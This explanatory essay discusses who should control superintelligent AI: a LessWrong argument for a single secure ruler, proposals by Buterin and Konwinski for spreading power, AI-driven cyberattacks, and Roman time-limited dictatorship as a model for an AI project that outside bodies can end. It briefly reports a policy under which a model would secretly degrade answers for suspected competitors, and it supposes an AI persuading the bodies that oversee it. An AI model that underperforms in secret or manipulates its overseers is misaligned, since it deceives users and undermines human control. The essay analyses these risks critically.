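*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the forum LessWrong, makes a much bolder case for centralisation. It argues that if one person or a small group controlled a superintelligence that obeyed orders and had no rivals, things would probably end well, because secure power would make an ordinary person better. Most people expect such a concentration of power to end terribly.

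The argument begins with the claim that most people, including most powerful people, care at least a little about others. Rulers have usually hurt their subjects because they feared rivals, wanted resources or didn't understand what they were doing. Russian nobles, for example, generally exploited their serfs because freeing them would have been expensive, not because they were sadists.

A ruler with a superintelligence would not need anyone's labour or have reason to fear a revolt, and he could ask it for the truth. He could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, so even weak goodwill would be enough for him to do it. He would also have centuries to hear criticism and reconsider, and most people would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy.

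The author estimates a 90 to 99% chance that the results would be good or very good, and a 1 to 10% chance that the ruler would be cruel enough to make them horrible. He admits these guesses are very uncertain. He would prefer to slow down or pause AI development, and he thinks a small group would be safer than one person.

One reader compared the argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". He objected that ordinary evil is hurting people for a small gain, so it is no comfort that past rulers had something to gain. The author replied that someone with unlimited wealth would have no profit left to make. That is a fair answer about greed, but it doesn't cover rulers who enjoy being obeyed or who hurt people for the sake of a doctrine.

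The historical evidence is also weaker than the post suggests. The post claims that famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, depending on how one counts deaths that rulers accepted as a side effect. But in the five episodes compared earlier, the two famines killed about 21 to 54 million people, while the Nazis, the Terror and Khmer Rouge violence killed about 12 to 20 million. That is less than five times as many, and possibly about the same number. Hitler's government also used trains and men to murder Jews while it was losing a war, so scarcity and fear of defeat can't explain all the killing.

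Caplan's view that Stalin and Mao were secure even during the famines also counts against the post. One could reply that neither was safe from old age and both still had rivals to fear. This is true, but it means we can't learn from any past ruler whether complete security improves people.

An equally plausible theory predicts the opposite. People may behave decently largely because they depend on those around them, who can refuse to help, complain or leave. Cannon wants powerful agents to need cooperation for this reason. A ruler who needs nobody might lose his good habits, and might tell his AI to stop contradicting him. The author concedes that a ruler could give that order, but thinks it would be a sign of weakness, which he doesn't expect in the kind of person who seizes power. But he grants in a footnote that leaders tend to avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this could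 lead them to ask their AI for flattery.

Even if the theory is right, the ruler would have to win power before he could hold it securely. According to the post itself, competition for power tends to attract bad people and make them worse. Someone who had just defeated his rivals might kill them, or design an obedient police force, well before he had been secure long enough to become a better person.

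The estimate also covers only one ruler. If power passed through ten rulers, each with an independent 5% chance of being horrible, the chance that at least one would be horrible is about 40%. A single immortal ruler would avoid the repeated risk, but nobody could replace him if he turned out badly.

Whether the post's "good" outcomes are good enough depends on what counts as a loss. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Under the definition used so far, permanent subjection is an irrecoverable loss even if the ruler is generous. By that standard, most of the good outcomes would also be disasters unless the ruler eventually gave up power. Someone who cares only about how happy people are would disagree.

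### How widely could people share it?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Balance of power* (2025) that power now tends to concentrate unless people work against it. An organisation with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, so its lead keeps growing. Large organisations used to lose some of this advantage because they became clumsy and their knowledge spread as employees changed jobs and competitors copied them. But automation now lets a few people run a huge organisation, and companies can sell software that customers can use but not examine or change.

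Buterin wants laws and tools that make knowledge spread faster, so that organisations can become powerful but still be challenged. Blockchain Commons quotes his later description of the aim as "preventing the winner from having total victory". If losing a race did not mean losing everything, developers and governments would have less reason to take desperate risks to win it. Similarly, during Spain's transition to democracy, Franco's officials could give up power without losing their jobs or their freedom.

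Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a similar case for science in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He takes the dangers of AI seriously but thinks a few companies should not decide who may study it. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

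He favours openness within limits. He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and governments would share enough computing power for independent scientists to work on leading models. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly find and correct mistakes.

Aviation is an encouraging example partly because engineers can study a crash and fix the next aeroplane, which they could not do after an AI mistake that killed everyone. Independent researchers could still find faults before a disaster, without the model being released to the public. Konwinski's commons is therefore closer to having several developers than to wide release.

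He also points to the internet, whose inventors chose open protocols that anyone could build on. This led to an enormous number of new businesses, but it didn't stop power from concentrating later. Amazon, Microsoft and Google grew, helped by the open internet, and now control most of the computing capacity that a research commons would need.

Wide release has the advantage that nobody can take the AI away afterwards. If a government became oppressive or a company started abusing its position, people would still have their copies. Cheap access over the internet doesn't offer this protection, because the company can cut off any user.

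The LessWrong post accepts that open models probably make the world safer today, but objects to releasing AI that can invent new weapons or quickly build better AI. It compares such a system to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. An attacker would need only one method that worked, so defenders would have to stop every kind of attack, including ones nobody had thought of.

Suppose a million people each had AI that could help them destroy civilisation, and nobody could defend against it. To keep the total risk over a century at 5%, about the middle of the post's range for a horrible ruler, each person's chance of doing it would have to be about one in two billion a year. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. If defences usually worked, the people with access could be far less reliable, so the argument depends heavily on whether defence can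 keep up.

Cybersecurity provides some early evidence. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. It studied repairs that had not yet reached users and worked out which flaws they fixed. By contrast, PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

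If defenders get the best models first, they have roughly six or seven months to repair weaknesses before attackers can download equally good models. Users have to install the repairs quickly, because repairs can show attackers where to look. The delay helps only when a weakness can be repaired. It helps with browsers, which engineers can update within days, but not with unknown diseases, because nobody can update the human body to resist them.

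The post argues that preventing such attacks would require constant surveillance of computers and factories, which would put power back in a few hands. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis raises the same problem. People who favour wide release therefore need either good defences or a way to tell which models are too dangerous to release. The second is difficult because a downloaded model can become more dangerous as people find new ways to use it.

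### Power with an end date

The Roman Republic centralised power temporarily in emergencies. One of the two consuls, usually at the Senate's request, named a dictator, whom the other magistrates had to obey. The dictator had to step down when he had finished his assigned task or after six months, whichever came first. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated an invading army and resigned after about two weeks.

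Romans appointed dictators more than seventy times before the end of the third century BC, and as far as the records show, none kept the office by force. If each had had a 5% chance of refusing to leave, the chance that all seventy left would have been about 3%. Many dictators had minor tasks, such as holding an election when both consuls were away, and some of the earliest may be legendary, which makes the record a little less impressive.

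The time limit worked while other people could enforce it. The dictator's soldiers were citizens who expected to go home, and his fellow nobles could damage his career afterwards. By the first century BC, long foreign wars had produced armies that depended on their generals for pay and land. Lucius Cornelius Sulla marched on Rome with such an army and won a civil war. In 82 BC the Romans made him dictator with no time limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate.

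Sulla resigned within about three years, and he seems to have thought that his new laws would stop anyone from following his example. But other generals had seen him take power with an army. Julius Caesar started another civil war in 49 BC and became dictator for eleven days, just long enough to hold elections. He later took the office for a year, then for ten years, and finally for life in 44 BC, about a month before senators killed him.

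The consul Mark Antony then abolished the dictatorship but did nothing about the armies. In 43 BC he and two allies took similar powers under another name, and by 30 BC one of those allies, the future emperor Augustus, had defeated all his rivals.

A temporary AI project would need someone outside it who could make it stop. Its contract might expire after five years, but if its AI ran the army and the police, its leaders could choose whether to give up power, as Sulla could. The deadline would be more believable if other governments controlled some of the chips and data centres, and if human soldiers and officials could refuse to help the project stay in power.

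The project should end unless others vote to extend it, because if ending it required a vote, it could survive just by delaying that vote. Suppose that five outside bodies vote on an extension, and that the project has an independent 20% chance of controlling each one. It would have a 6% chance of controlling a majority, but only a 0.03% chance of controlling all five.

Requiring all five to agree would therefore be much safer against capture, but it would bring back the problem of the Polish veto. If each body had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to extend a project that people still needed, at least one would refuse 41% of the time, while a majority would refuse less than 1% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the bodies decide independently, but an AI that could persuade one of them might persuade all five.

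Inspectors would need to learn enough to detect abuse without learning how to copy the AI. The LessWrong post suggests that AI systems open to public checking might answer security questions while keeping everything else private, and that several parties might share control through encryption. Nobody has shown that this would work against a project far more capable than its inspectors.

Even honest inspectors might hesitate to end the project. Stead and Hobbs warn that societies could become dependent on an AI system because the alternatives have disappeared. After five years, hospitals, banks and power stations might all rely on the project's AI, and switching it off could cost many lives. Each extension would make the next one harder to refuse. Keeping a few independent developers in business, with models nearly as good, would let people end the project without losing its services.
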